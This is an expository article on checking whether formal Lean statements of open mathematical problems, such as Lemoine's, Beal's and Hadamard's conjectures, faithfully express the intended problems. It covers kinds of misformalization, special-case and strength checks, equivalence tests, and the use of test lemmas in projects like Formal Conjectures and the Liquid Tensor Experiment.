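# Validating a formal statement of an open problem against known results and special cases

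## What a formal statement of an open problem is, and how it can be wrong

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program confirms that each proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Mathematicians also use these programs to state unsolved problems. A formal statement of an open problem gives people and automated provers a fixed target, but it comes without a proof, and a missing condition or a mistake in a definition can turn it into a different problem, sometimes a trivial one. Validating the statement means finding out whether it expresses the problem mathematicians have in mind.

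Much of this work is done in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and relies on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Mathlib defines notions such as prime number, polynomial and group, so someone stating a conjecture about primes doesn't have to define them again. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open repository of problems stated in this way. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, count 7,559 statements in it, of which 1,642 are open research problems. The others are solved problems, textbook facts and small tests of definitions.

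### What the kernel certifies

Lean's kernel is a small program that takes a formal statement and a finished proof and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The check is the same whether a mathematician, an automated search or a language model produced the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that once readers have satisfied themselves that the statement is right, they can leave the correctness of every line of the proof to the kernel.

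The saving depends on that first step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of the problem sets used to score AI provers, describes the kernel as a trust boundary. The kernel makes it certain that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem in the source or that the source had the problem right. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in algebra, says that a verified proof of a flawed statement "would be mathematically meaningless". That is a little strong, since the proof still establishes something, but the proof does not settle the original question.

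A formal statement's name doesn't guarantee that it expresses the named problem either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns newcomers that a user can write a complicated formula and call it the Riemann hypothesis when it is something else. Mathlib contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures, which its maintainers have checked. For any other claim, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm, as part of verification, that the formal statement matches the mathematics. A flaw in the kernel, which might let through a proof of something false, is a separate risk and doesn't affect whether a statement expresses the right problem.

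### A statement with its proof left blank

In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof. Lean accepts a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, but it issues a warning and lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions, so anyone who looks can see that the theorem is unproved. Lean checks the statement itself only to make sure that every symbol is defined and every operation receives the right kind of object. This check rejects meaningless statements but does not detect a statement that means something other than what was intended.

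Lemoine's conjecture is a short example. On paper, it is the claim that every odd integer from 7 upward is the sum of a prime and twice a prime; 7, for instance, is 3 + 2 · 2. Google DeepMind's *Lemoine's conjectures*, a page of the repository's documentation, gives the Lean version, set out here over five lines with its blank proof:

```
theorem lemoine_conjecture
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 6 < n) (odd : Odd n) :
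    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ),
      Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + 2 * q = n := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, which has no effect on its meaning. The second introduces a natural number `n` and the hypotheses that `n` is greater than 6 and that `n` is odd. The names before the inner colons, `hn` and `odd`, are only labels that a proof can use to refer to these hypotheses. The colon at the end of the line separates the assumptions from the conclusion. The third line begins the conclusion with "there exist natural numbers `p` and `q` such that", and the fourth states that `p` is prime, `q` is prime, and `p` plus twice `q` equals `n`, with these conditions joined by the sign for "and". `:= by` begins a proof, and `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof.

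This reading depends on `Odd` and `Nat.Prime` meaning what a mathematician expects. Here they come from Mathlib, where thousands of proved theorems use them. If the formalizer had written a private definition of "prime" that included 1, the five lines could look the same, but the problem would be easier. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of AI provers on conjectures about integer sequences, conjectures about whole numbers carry relatively little of this risk because they involve only integers and elementary operations. Hartshorne's conjecture, also in the repository, is about as short in Lean as Lemoine's, but it concerns vector bundles on projective space, so understanding it requires following a long chain of definitions.

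Some problems require both an answer and a proof, so their formal statements leave a blank for each. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. The kernel can verify that a proposed answer is correct, but not that it is useful. If the problem is to find which numbers have a property P, a prover could answer "the set of numbers with property P" and prove it immediately. The entry for the *Formal Conjectures* repository in Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves it to people to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

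### Faithful, too strong, too weak, vacuous

The *intended statement* is the mathematical claim that specialists mean when they name the problem. The *formal statement* is the claim as written in the proof assistant's language, with every definition fixed. A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses the intended one, and a *misformalization* if it does not. The Lean version of Lemoine's conjecture above is faithful, and small changes to it produce each of the main kinds of misformalization.

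Without the hypothesis `6 < n`, the statement is *too strong*, meaning that it implies more than the intended one. It now covers `n` = 5, which is not a prime plus twice a prime because the smallest such sum is 2 + 2 · 2 = 6. This version is easy to refute, but the refutation provides no information about Lemoine's conjecture.

Restoring the hypothesis and deleting `Nat.Prime q` instead makes the statement *too weak*, meaning that it claims less than the open problem. Every odd number above 6 is 3 plus an even number, so `p` = 3 and `q` = (`n` − 3)/2 always work, and the statement is easy to prove.

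Changing `6 < n` to `n < 0` makes the statement *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. No natural number is below 0, so the kernel will accept a one-line proof of the statement.

A formal statement can be too strong in one case and too weak in others. Omitting both `6 < n` and `Nat.Prime q` makes the statement false at `n = 1` and trivial for every other odd `n`.

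### Lean's conventions

A careful reader of Lemoine's conjecture would not make those changes. The errors that careful people miss often come from differences between Lean's arithmetic and arithmetic on paper. In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of its type, so an operation returns a default value where mathematicians leave it undefined, and Lean gives no warning when a statement relies on one.

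Three conventions cause most of the confusion. The natural numbers start at 0, but many papers start them at 1. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero gives 0, so 2/0 = 0.

Legendre's conjecture, that a prime always lies between consecutive squares, shows the effect of starting the natural numbers at 0. There is no prime between 0² and 1², so a version for all natural numbers is false at n = 0. Google DeepMind's *Legendre's conjecture* therefore includes the condition n ≥ 1, which an author who counts from 1 might not think to write. With truncated subtraction, a − b = 0 holds for natural numbers whenever a is at most b, not only when the two are equal. With division by zero defined as 0, the equation 1/x = 0, which normally has no solution, is true at x = 0.

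The type of a number matters too. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 · 2 equals 0 if the numbers are typed as natural numbers and 1 if they are typed as fractions. Firsching and colleagues use this example to explain why the repository fixes the type of an answer in advance.

### Why a solved theorem is easier to trust

All these errors can also occur in the statement of a proved theorem, but formalizing the known proof in Lean exposes most of them. If the statement lacks a hypothesis, the step that needs it fails. If it has an unnecessary hypothesis, the proof never uses it. If its hypotheses contradict each other, one line can replace a long argument. This check is imperfect, because someone who looks for any proof rather than the published one may accept a suspiciously short one. An open problem has no known proof to check the statement against, and Firsching and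 colleagues call it notoriously difficult to formalize a problem correctly without also giving a formal proof.

*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes formalizing statistical learning theory in Lean with AI agents, gives an example of this safeguard. Three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for an integral, which can work for a monotone function but fails in general. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a human constructed explicit counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when a `sorry` persists. This advice is of almost no use for an open problem, because everyone expects the proof to fail even if the statement is correct.

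In *Discussion* (2025), the chat thread that Firsching opened when the repository launched, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that he would never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures "because there are no guardrails". He also doubted that AI drafts saved any work once people had checked them properly. Alex Kontorovich, who had just used a language model to draft a conjecture about primes, shared this distrust but found editing a draft much easier than writing one. Contributors have since followed Kontorovich's approach, and most recent submissions to the repository involve AI tools, though a human reviewer must still approve each one.

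### Where the errors come from

The terms "too strong", "too weak" and "vacuous" describe how a formal statement differs from the intended one. Firsching and colleagues classify misformalizations by where the error enters, with six types grouped into three levels.

At the *translation* level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translates it incorrectly. A *syntactic* error comes from misunderstanding how Lean parses an expression. One Erdős problem asks whether the upper limit of a ratio is infinite. In the formal version, a misplaced bracket put "equals infinity" inside the limit, so Lean took the upper limit of the truth values of an equation instead of the ratios. A *semantic* error comes from misunderstanding how Lean represents objects or operations, including the conventions about zero. Another example is a definition of polynomials "with all coefficients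 odd". In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those beyond the degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous. A *misrepresentation* error is a plain mistranslation, such as a dropped hypothesis or a wrong quantifier. One problem asked whether a graph with certain properties exists, but the formal version fixed the set of vertices first and asked for a graph on that set.

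At the *underspecified* level, the informal text is accurate but leaves something out because its author assumes readers know the field. Firsching and colleagues call this type *implicit conventions*. For example, a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list concerns two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, neither of them too small, and asks whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. Green meant the question for large N, but the formal version covered every N from 1 up. It fails for N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime.

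At the *source* level, the informal text itself differs from what its author intended, so even a perfect translation is a misformalization. A *reporting* error is introduced when later papers restate a problem. Erdős and Hajnal asked in 1968 for a graph whose subgraphs of a certain size need at most countably many colours; a 1969 paper omitted the "at most", and the altered question has a trivial solution. A *mathematical* error is in the original statement, as in an Erdős problem whose text lacked an upper bound and was trivial if taken literally. Such cases are the reason to define faithfulness by what specialists mean rather than by the literal text.

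For a Lean expert who does not know the field, errors get harder to repair with each level, and source errors are the hardest. The level of an error does not determine its direction. The semantic slip about odd coefficients could make a theorem vacuous, while the unstated convention in Green's problem made the statement too strong.

### Five views on what to check

An open problem has no proof to expose mistakes in its formal statement, so people who write and use these statements rely on other checks. They disagree about which of five checks deserves the most weight. Some would derive settled results from the formal statement, or prove easy facts with the same definitions, and take a failure as a sign of error. Others would check that counterexamples to a stronger claim do not also refute this one. A third group would have several people or programs write the statement independently, then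 prove the versions equivalent. A fourth group would rely on expert reading, and they hold that only a person who knows the problem can judge whether the Lean text captures it. A fifth group would run automated provers on the statement and its negation, since Firsching (2025) argues in *The Formal Conjectures repo* that a statement is likely to be wrong if either has a trivial proof.

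## What a check against a known result can rule out in principle

Checking a formal statement against a known result can expose some errors but not others, however careful the check. Let I be the intended statement and F the formal one. If F is faithful, each implies the other. A misformalization usually breaks one of these implications, and which one matters depends on whether someone eventually proves or refutes F.

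### Two directions of implication

A proof of the formal statement F settles the original problem only if F implies the intended statement I. If F is too weak, as when a formal version of Lemoine's conjecture omits the condition that q is prime, the problem remains open even after F is proved. A proof of an F that is too strong still settles the problem, because it establishes I and something extra.

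A disproof of F shows that I is false only if I implies F. The version of Lemoine's conjecture that covers n = 5 fails this condition. If F is too weak, disproving it also disproves I, because I implies F.

Somebody must be able to prove the implication while I is still open. In ordinary logic, "F implies I" is true whenever I is true, regardless of F. If Lemoine's conjecture is true, then so is "2 + 2 = 4 implies Lemoine's conjecture", but nobody can use that to turn a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 into a proof of the conjecture.

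People who write a formal statement rarely know whether it will be proved or disproved. In 2026, the Jacobian conjecture was disproved by a counterexample, while OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof. Firsching and colleagues report that the formal versions of both results used statements already in the repository. When a conjecture turns out to be false, the repository's guidelines have contributors replace the statement P with its negation. Negation turns a statement that is too strong into one that is too weak, and vice versa. If P was stronger than the conjecture, a proof of "not P" is not enough to refute the conjecture.

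A proof can sometimes establish more than the formal statement claims. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an automated prover, on a version of Erdős Problem 124 that contained an unintended extra hypothesis. According to Firsching and colleagues, the proof never used that hypothesis, so it also established the version without it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the result as a proof of something weaker than Erdős intended, so even without the hypothesis, the statement is apparently still weaker than I.

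The two errors also distort the scores of AI provers in opposite ways. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 benchmark problems that were unprovable as written. Two provers that had solved none of the flawed versions solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates.

### Restricting the statement to a solved case

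Most open problems have a part that mathematicians have already settled. To run a special-case check, one finds the restriction that reduces the problem to that part, applies the same restriction to the formal statement while keeping the formal statement's own definitions, and tries to prove or refute the restricted statement.

Beal's conjecture, for example, is that if Aˣ + Bʸ = Cᶻ, where all the variables are positive integers and x, y and z are greater than 2, then A, B and C have a common prime factor. The American Mathematical Society's *Beal Prize* page calls it a generalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that Aⁿ + Bⁿ = Cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2.

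Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Beal conjecture when the exponents x, y and z all equal the same n > 2. In that case, the conjecture is that any solution of Aⁿ + Bⁿ = Cⁿ in positive integers has a prime p dividing A, B and C. Dividing all three by p gives a smaller solution with the same exponent, and the same step can then be repeated. Positive integers cannot shrink forever, so no solution exists.

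If someone refutes the restricted statement, F is false, because F covers that case. An open conjecture may well be false, so this alone would not show a mistake. But K is true, so a faithful F would have become a true statement under the restriction, and this F is therefore unfaithful. Firsching and colleagues accordingly treat a disproof of an easy special case as a sign that some definition may be wrong.

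A proof of the restricted statement shows only that F is not too strong in that case. It cannot reveal that F is too weak. If F is too weak, then I implies F, so K implies the restricted F. Since K is true, the restricted F is also true and cannot be refuted. For example, Lemoine's conjecture without the condition on q holds at 7, 9, 11 and every larger odd number.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built from a collection of research problems, contains 200 formal statements. For 50 problems with known solutions, it proves the formal version using public Lean proofs or recomputed certificates. It calls this "corroboration of fidelity", which is fair because each proof rules out a statement that is false by mistake, but not one that is easier than the original.

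A correctly proved theorem can mislead readers if the name of a definition doesn't match its meaning. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which `IsPrime(p)` means that p is prime and greater than 3. The library can correctly prove that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` just means "prime" will believe a false theorem, since 2 and 3 are exceptions.

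A faulty definition can make a statement too weak or too strong, depending on where it appears. In Guu's example it is in the hypothesis, so the theorem covers fewer numbers than intended and is too weak. If the same definition replaced `Nat.Prime` in Lemoine's conjecture, it would be in the conclusion and make the statement too strong. The smallest possible sum would be 5 + 2 · 5 = 15, so the check at n = 7 would fail. A special-case check can therefore catch a bad definition in one statement and miss it in another.

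### When the derivation ignores the conjecture

Testers may prefer to state the known result K separately, in Mathlib's own terms, and prove that the formal statement F implies K. This does not test whether F is too weak, because once K has a proof, "F implies K" is provable whatever F is.

In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days. Let `fermat_proof` stand for that proof, and `BealDraft` for any attempt at stating Beal's conjecture. Lean will accept this:

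```
theorem draft_implies_fermat (h : BealDraft) :
    FermatLastTheorem :=
  fermat_proof
```

The proof does not use `h`, the assumption that the draft is true. Suppose the draft omits the word "prime" and requires only that some positive integer p divide A, B and C. Then the draft is trivial because p = 1 always works, but the theorem above still compiles. The derivation by division no longer compiles, because dividing by 1 gives the same solution back and the argument cannot continue.

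The same thing happens when people test whether two formal statements are equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean, because Mathlib proves both and each implication can be proved without using its assumption. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research mathematics, notes more generally that a theorem automation can prove by itself "is implied by anything". Better provers make the problem worse because they can prove more conclusions without the assumption. In Li and colleagues' experiments, with two of four prompts, a language model proved both directions for about two in five pairs of statements that were not equivalent.

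A derivation of K from F is informative only if it uses substitution and similar steps, without relying on K's own proof. Li and colleagues make this precise by allowing only four kinds of step: rearranging a statement logically, substituting a particular value or expression for a variable, rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, and weakening the statement, for instance by dropping one of two joined claims or adding a hypothesis. Every step preserves implication, and none proves anything by itself. They require a chain of such steps in each direction because they want equivalence. For a special case, a chain from F to K is enough.

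Setting x = y = z = n in Beal's conjecture is a substitution in this sense. Dividing out the prime p is not, since it takes some arithmetic, but it seems unreasonable to reject the derivation for that. The arithmetic is elementary and uses nothing from the proof of Fermat's theorem. A more forgiving test is to replace F with a trivially true statement. If the derivation still works, it does not depend on F.

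Software can apply part of this test, with varying success:

- *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, an automated equivalence test. When a library search proves the goal, BEq+ checks that the proof uses the other statement.
- *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark of translations between proof assistants, sets up each attempt so that a successful proof has to invoke the assumed statement.
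- *AIProver* first asks whether automation can prove either statement alone and, with one exception, counts both directions as failed if it can.

The fact that a proof mentions the assumption is weak evidence that it needs it. Li and colleagues describe a BEq+ proof in which the assumed statement appears but isn't needed, and BEq+ accepted 54 of the 100 non-equivalent pairs they assembled for testing. Their own audit checks that every step in the complete proof object, which the kernel also checks, is of an allowed kind. It accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs. *AIProver*'s rule is safe but too strict for a check against a known theorem K. If automation can find K's proof in the library, the rule rejects every derivation of K, including the good ones, so a tester would have to make that proof unavailable to the prover.

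A failed derivation is weak evidence. Even under the best prompt, Li and colleagues' audit failed to certify 77 of 407 equivalent pairs. *ITPEval* likewise warns that equivalent statements can fail its check, because a failure means only that a restricted search found no proof.

### Deriving something nobody has proved

One way around the trap is a strength check, which means using a short argument to derive from F a statement C that is itself open or very hard. Since nobody can prove C outright, the derivation has to use F. If F were trivial or vacuous, combining its easy proof with the short derivation would give an easy proof of C. So F is at least about as hard as C, which rules out the worst kinds of weakness.

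A consequence stops being a useful test once its proof is in the library. Before 2026, Fermat's Last Theorem would have been a good test of a Lean statement of Beal's conjecture, because the theorem had a proof on paper but no complete formal one.

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* considered such a check in June 2025 for the Bateman–Horn conjecture, whose formal statement Alex Kontorovich had drafted with a language model. The conjecture takes a finite list of polynomials and predicts how many whole numbers n up to x make all their values prime. Schinzel's hypothesis H, which Subwiki's *Schinzel's hypothesis H* lists as the weaker conjecture, asserts only that infinitely many such n exist, under conditions that exclude obvious obstructions. If the predicted count grows without limit, there must be infinitely many such n, so the derivation is short. In the thread that Firsching had opened,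 Kontorovich suggested proving this implication in Lean. Paul Lezeau, another contributor, agreed and wrote that formalizing such proofs is often a good way to spot misformalizations.

Kontorovich's draft turned out to have two errors, and this particular check would have passed both. The prediction has roughly the form

(C/D) · x/(log x)ᵏ,

where k is the number of polynomials, C is a positive constant that depends on them, and D is the product of their degrees. The draft left out D. For the single polynomial n² + 1 this makes the predicted count twice as large as it should be, but the count still grows without limit, and hypothesis H follows just as before.

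Solved cases would not have revealed the missing D. For a single polynomial, the known case is Dirichlet's theorem on linear polynomials such as 4n + 1, where D equals 1. *Two theorems and five conjectures about forms with infinitely many primes* notes that nobody has even proved that any polynomial of higher degree takes infinitely many prime values. A computer count of primes of the form n² + 1 would have suggested an error by a factor of two, though a finite count cannot refute a claim about the limit. In the end, the mathematician Will Sawin noticed the omission.

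Lezeau pointed out that the draft also allowed constant polynomials. Their values never change, so the predicted growth is wrong and the statement is refutable. A strength check cannot detect this kind of error, because a false statement implies everything. A refutable F therefore implies hypothesis H, the Riemann hypothesis and any other open problem. Even a derivation that does not exploit the falsity of F gives no warning, because hypothesis H concerns only non-constant polynomials and the argument never uses the constant case. A strength check therefore needs to be accompanied by a serious attempt to refute F.

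### Counterexamples to stronger claims

Many conjectures have conditions that mathematicians added because the claim fails without them. Counterexamples to the stronger claim provide another check. If one of them refutes F but not I, F is too strong.

*Beal's conjecture*, a page on the prime number website PrimePages, gives two examples useful for checking a formal statement of the conjecture. The terms of 2⁵ + 7² = 3⁴ have no common factor, but one exponent is 2. This equation would refute a formal version that required exponents of at least 2 instead of more than 2, an error of one symbol. In the equations 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹, the terms share the factor 2. The case 2³ + 2³ = 2⁴ would refute a formal version that left out the conclusion about common factors and claimed there are no solutions at all.

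F passes this check if it is faithful, but also if it is too weak, because any counterexample to a too-weak F would also be a counterexample to I. A vacuous F has no counterexamples. Someone who tests only with counterexamples could therefore keep adding hypotheses until nothing satisfies them, and each addition would seem to improve F.

An object that satisfies F's hypotheses rules out vacuity. PlanetMath's *Beal conjecture* (2013) lists the equation 1838³ + 97414³ = 5514⁴, in which 1838 divides all three bases. It meets every hypothesis of Beal's conjecture, so if it also meets those of F, then F is not vacuous. Looking for such an object would have exposed the flaw that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in a combinatorics problem. The hypotheses required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence, which was impossible as written, so the statement could be proved by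 contradiction without any combinatorics.

Finding a satisfying object is much harder when the problem concerns elaborate structures. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which comes with a Lean formalization of results in geometry, acknowledges that its definitions could be unsatisfiable, in which case the main theorems would apply to no manifold. Lean would not report an error, since an empty definition creates no contradiction. The paper mentions checking the definitions against examples as one remedy, but an example of a manifold may itself require a long formal construction.

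### Why finitely many tests cannot fix the statement

Suppose I has the form "P(n) for all n", and people have tested F at finitely many values of n. Let N be the largest value they tested. The statement "P(n) for all n up to N" implies P(n) at every tested value, so it passes all of those tests. It also passes every counterexample check that I passes, because anything that refuted it would also refute I. Yet it leaves out infinitely many cases. Testing larger values only raises N, and the same argument applies.

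The truncated statement can be trivial compared with the original. According to PlanetMath, Dan Vanderkam verified Beal's conjecture for all values of the six variables up to 1000. The conjecture restricted to this range is therefore settled, and no test within the range can distinguish it from the full conjecture.

Checking that a formal statement also implies an open case can rule out trivial versions, but not every version that is weaker than intended. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that one of size 4k exists for every positive integer k. Firsching and colleagues describe stating it together with the solved cases, k up to 166, and the first open case, k = 167. A formal version that yields the case k = 167 by substitution cannot be trivial, since that case is open. But the weaker statement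 "a Hadamard matrix of size 4k exists for every k up to 167" also yields that case and passes all the tests at smaller k.

Take any finite list of consequences of the intended statement I, which may include deep theorems and open problems, and let F be the statement that all of them are true. F passes every check that consists of deriving something on the list, but it is as strong as I only if the listed consequences together imply I.

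People sometimes accidentally restrict a statement to finite objects. If a problem includes infinite graphs but the formal version assumes a finite set of vertices, every test on a finite graph will succeed despite this error.

Small tests are still worth running because many real errors occur at small values. The repository once defined polynomial growth of a group by requiring that the number of elements within n steps of the identity be at most C · nᵈ for every n, including 0. At n = 0 the number of elements is 1, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. If d = 0, the bound is the constant C, which any infinite group eventually exceeds. The definition therefore excluded the integers under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth, so testing that group would have revealed the mistake. Firsching and colleagues give the correction, which is to require the bound only for n > 0.

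### Bounds from above and below

Known implications can also bound the strength of the formal statement F. Suppose U is known to imply the intended statement I, and I is known to imply L. Proving that U implies F shows that F is no stronger than U, and proving that F implies L shows that F is at least as strong as L. The intended statement lies in the same range, so the narrower the range, the less F can differ from it.

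For Schinzel's hypothesis H, the Bateman–Horn conjecture can serve as U. Two weaker conjectures can serve as L: Dickson's, about any finite list of linear polynomials, and Bunyakovsky's, about a single polynomial of any degree. Suppose a draft of hypothesis H covers only these two cases. Bateman–Horn implies the draft, and the draft implies both weaker conjectures. But hypothesis H also implies that n² + 1 and n² + 3 are both prime for infinitely many n, and the draft doesn't cover that pair.

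Each bound can also fail in the ways described above. If U is refutable, it implies F whatever F is, and if L has a proof, F implies L whatever F is. The bounds are also formal statements and may contain mistakes. If U, F and L all use the same faulty definition of "prime", the implications between them can still hold. Similarly, Guu points out that when two libraries are connected, a proof that two formal objects have the same structure does not establish that either is the object mathematicians intended.

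The range closes completely only when U and L are the same statement. The check is then a proof that F is equivalent to that statement, so F represents the open problem only as faithfully as that statement does.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute F restricted to a solved case | F too strong within that case, including through a faulty definition | F too weak or vacuous; F too strong outside that case |
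| Derive a known theorem from F without using the theorem's own proof | F too weak to yield the theorem | F too strong; F too weak in parts the derivation does not use |
| Derive a known theorem from F by any proof | None, once the theorem has a proof | All |
| Strength check: derive an open or hard consequence from F | F trivial, vacuous or too weak to yield the consequence | F refutable or otherwise too strong; F too weak elsewhere |
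| Try an object that refutes a stronger claim | F too strong at that object | F too weak or vacuous; F too strong at other objects |
| Find an object that satisfies F's hypotheses | F vacuous | F too strong; F too weak without being vacuous |
| Test finitely many values of n | F false at a tested value | F too weak; F false only at untested values |
| Prove U implies F and F implies L | F stronger than U or weaker than L, if U is not refutable and L has no proof | Any difference from I within the range; a faulty definition shared by U, F and L |

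## The case for testing a statement on solved cases

Many people who write formal statements rely heavily on tests, although no finite set of tests can prove a statement faithful. They think a new definition should come with proofs of a few facts about familiar examples, and that a conjecture should appear next to its solved cases. A mathematician who sees that a definition gives the right answers for well-known objects has some reason to trust it, even without reading every line behind it.

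### Examples in the Liquid Tensor Experiment

A detailed early argument for this practice came from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. Scholze set the challenge because the proof involved too many objects to keep in mind at once. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists completed the project in July 2022.

The theorem is that certain groups, written Extⁱ(M, V), are zero for every i from 1 upward. Its Lean statement is a few lines long and closely resembles the version on paper, but that is little evidence that the two mean the same thing. Commelin and Topaz (2023), who led the project, point out in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* that a malicious contributor could have defined Ext so that it is always zero. The statement would look the same, and its proof would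 be trivial. A subtle honest mistake could have the same effect, and hardly anyone could rule it out by reading, because the theorem depends on several thousand definitions.

Commelin and Topaz think such mistakes are rare when an honest mathematician writes a formal proof, because the proof draws on that person's understanding of the objects. An open problem has no known proof, so we must rely more on examples to catch mistakes in its formal statement.

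The team added a folder of examples, each a small fact with a Lean proof. One is that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n, the group of remainders on division by n. For n = 2, this reflects the two ways to build a commutative group of four elements from two copies of ℤ/2, either as the remainders on division by 4 or as pairs of remainders on division by 2. If Ext were always zero, the example would be false for every n above 1, and nobody could have proved it.

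The examples for the real numbers are enough to identify them up to isomorphism. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* lists three facts: the reals are an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least one, any other such field is isomorphic to them, and the isomorphism is unique. A reader who trusts Lean's definition of a complete ordered field doesn't need to know how Mathlib constructs the reals. The Ext example is weaker, because a definition could give the correct result for ℤ/n and still be wrong for other groups.

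Some of the examples check a definition in both directions. Profinite sets, which also appear in the theorem, are topological spaces that are compact, Hausdorff and totally disconnected. The folder contains proofs that every profinite set in Lean has these three properties and that every space with these properties gives a profinite set in Lean. The first proof alone would not rule out a definition that left out some of these spaces.

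Commelin and Topaz call this kind of reasoning abductive, an inference to the best explanation. If the formal Ext behaves like Ext in every example, the simplest explanation is that it is Ext. They admit that this is not a proof and that no formal system can supply one. *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), which discusses a talk Commelin gave about the project, likewise argues that with thousands of definitions involved, even a reader who has a test suite must use abduction to work out what the proof is about.

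Examples can also come before the definition. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a definition as well as a proof, so the team could declare Ext without defining it and state facts it should satisfy, such as that Ext⁰(X, Y) is the group of maps from X to Y. Whoever later defined Ext had to make these facts provable. When the team extended Ext from single objects to complexes of objects, Lean flagged the proofs the change broke.

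Tests protect a repository of open problems in the same way. Firsching and colleagues note that an update to Mathlib can change a statement's meaning without changing its text. A conjecture whose proof is `sorry` keeps compiling after such a change as long as its symbols still make sense, but a finished proof of a test lemma stops compiling if the lemma becomes false.

### Tests in Formal Conjectures

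Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* are supposed to prove *test* and *API* statements about every new definition. A test statement is a sanity check, for example that a particular number has the defined property. An API statement is a basic result about the definition that other files can reuse. The repository contains 2,144 test and 608 API statements, together 36.4% of the total, and about 98% of each kind have complete proofs there. Many of these proofs are very short, because Lean's `decide` command can prove statements that reduce to a finite calculation.

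The repository has 2,923 solved research problems, but only 150 have a proof in the repository itself, and 42% have one if we count proofs elsewhere that the entries link to. A solved case does not test anything until someone formally proves or refutes its Lean version, because mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but nobody has confirmed that the Lean version is.

This imbalance is partly deliberate. To keep the repository small, its maintainers welcome proofs of up to about 25 to 50 lines and ask contributors to host longer ones elsewhere. As a result, Lean reruns mostly easy tests whenever someone builds the repository, while the deep solved cases, which test a definition harder, often lack a proof. Automated provers are reducing the imbalance. With access to Lean's tools, Claude Opus 5 proved 68 of a random sample of 100 statements that were not open problems. Half of the sample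 consisted of research problems that had already been solved.

Firsching and colleagues claim only that test lemmas reduce the risk of errors in edge cases. They expect attempts to prove or disprove the statements to expose a wider range of mistakes.

### Hadamard matrices, from one example to the conjecture

The repository's file on Hadamard matrices shows how a conjecture can stand beside its solved cases. The conjecture is that these square arrays of 1s and −1s exist in every size 4k. Google DeepMind's *Hadamard's conjecture*, the file's documentation page, builds up to it in four steps:

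1. A particular 12 × 12 matrix, which Hadamard constructed, satisfies the definition.
2. A Hadamard matrix of size 4k exists for every k up to 166.
3. One exists for k = 167, which was the first open case when contributors wrote the file.
4. One exists for every k.

The first step tests the definition on a single object that anyone can look up. The second is much harder, since a proof has to supply matrices for 166 sizes, which mathematicians needed decades to find. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that classical constructions cover every size below 92, but size 92 took a computer search, and 268 remained open until 1985.

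The steps are separate theorems that share the definition of a Hadamard matrix, so a mistake in the definition affects all of them. But if someone had typed 8 · k for 4 · k in the general conjecture, the special cases would stay the same and not reveal the error. A contributor can catch such an error by deriving each case from the conjecture. For example, giving `HadamardConjecture 167` as the proof of the third step makes Lean substitute 167 into the general statement and compare the result with the separate one. The derivation still depends on the conjecture's `sorry`, but it compiles only if the two statements match.

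The file also contains two definitions of a Hadamard matrix. One requires the determinant of an n × n matrix of 1s and −1s to have absolute value n^(n/2), the largest possible. The other requires the matrix times its transpose to equal n times the identity matrix. Hadamard proved that the two definitions are equivalent. The November 2025 version of the page includes this theorem in Lean, with a note that the formal proof still needs to be completed.

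A slip in the page's comments illustrates how a wrong definition could pass a sequence of solved cases. The comment on the first definition refers to an equality but prints the sign ≤. If the Lean definition contained the same slip, every matrix of 1s and −1s would count as a Hadamard matrix, because Hadamard proved that the inequality always holds. The 12 × 12 example and all the cases up to 166 would pass, and the open conjecture would be trivial.

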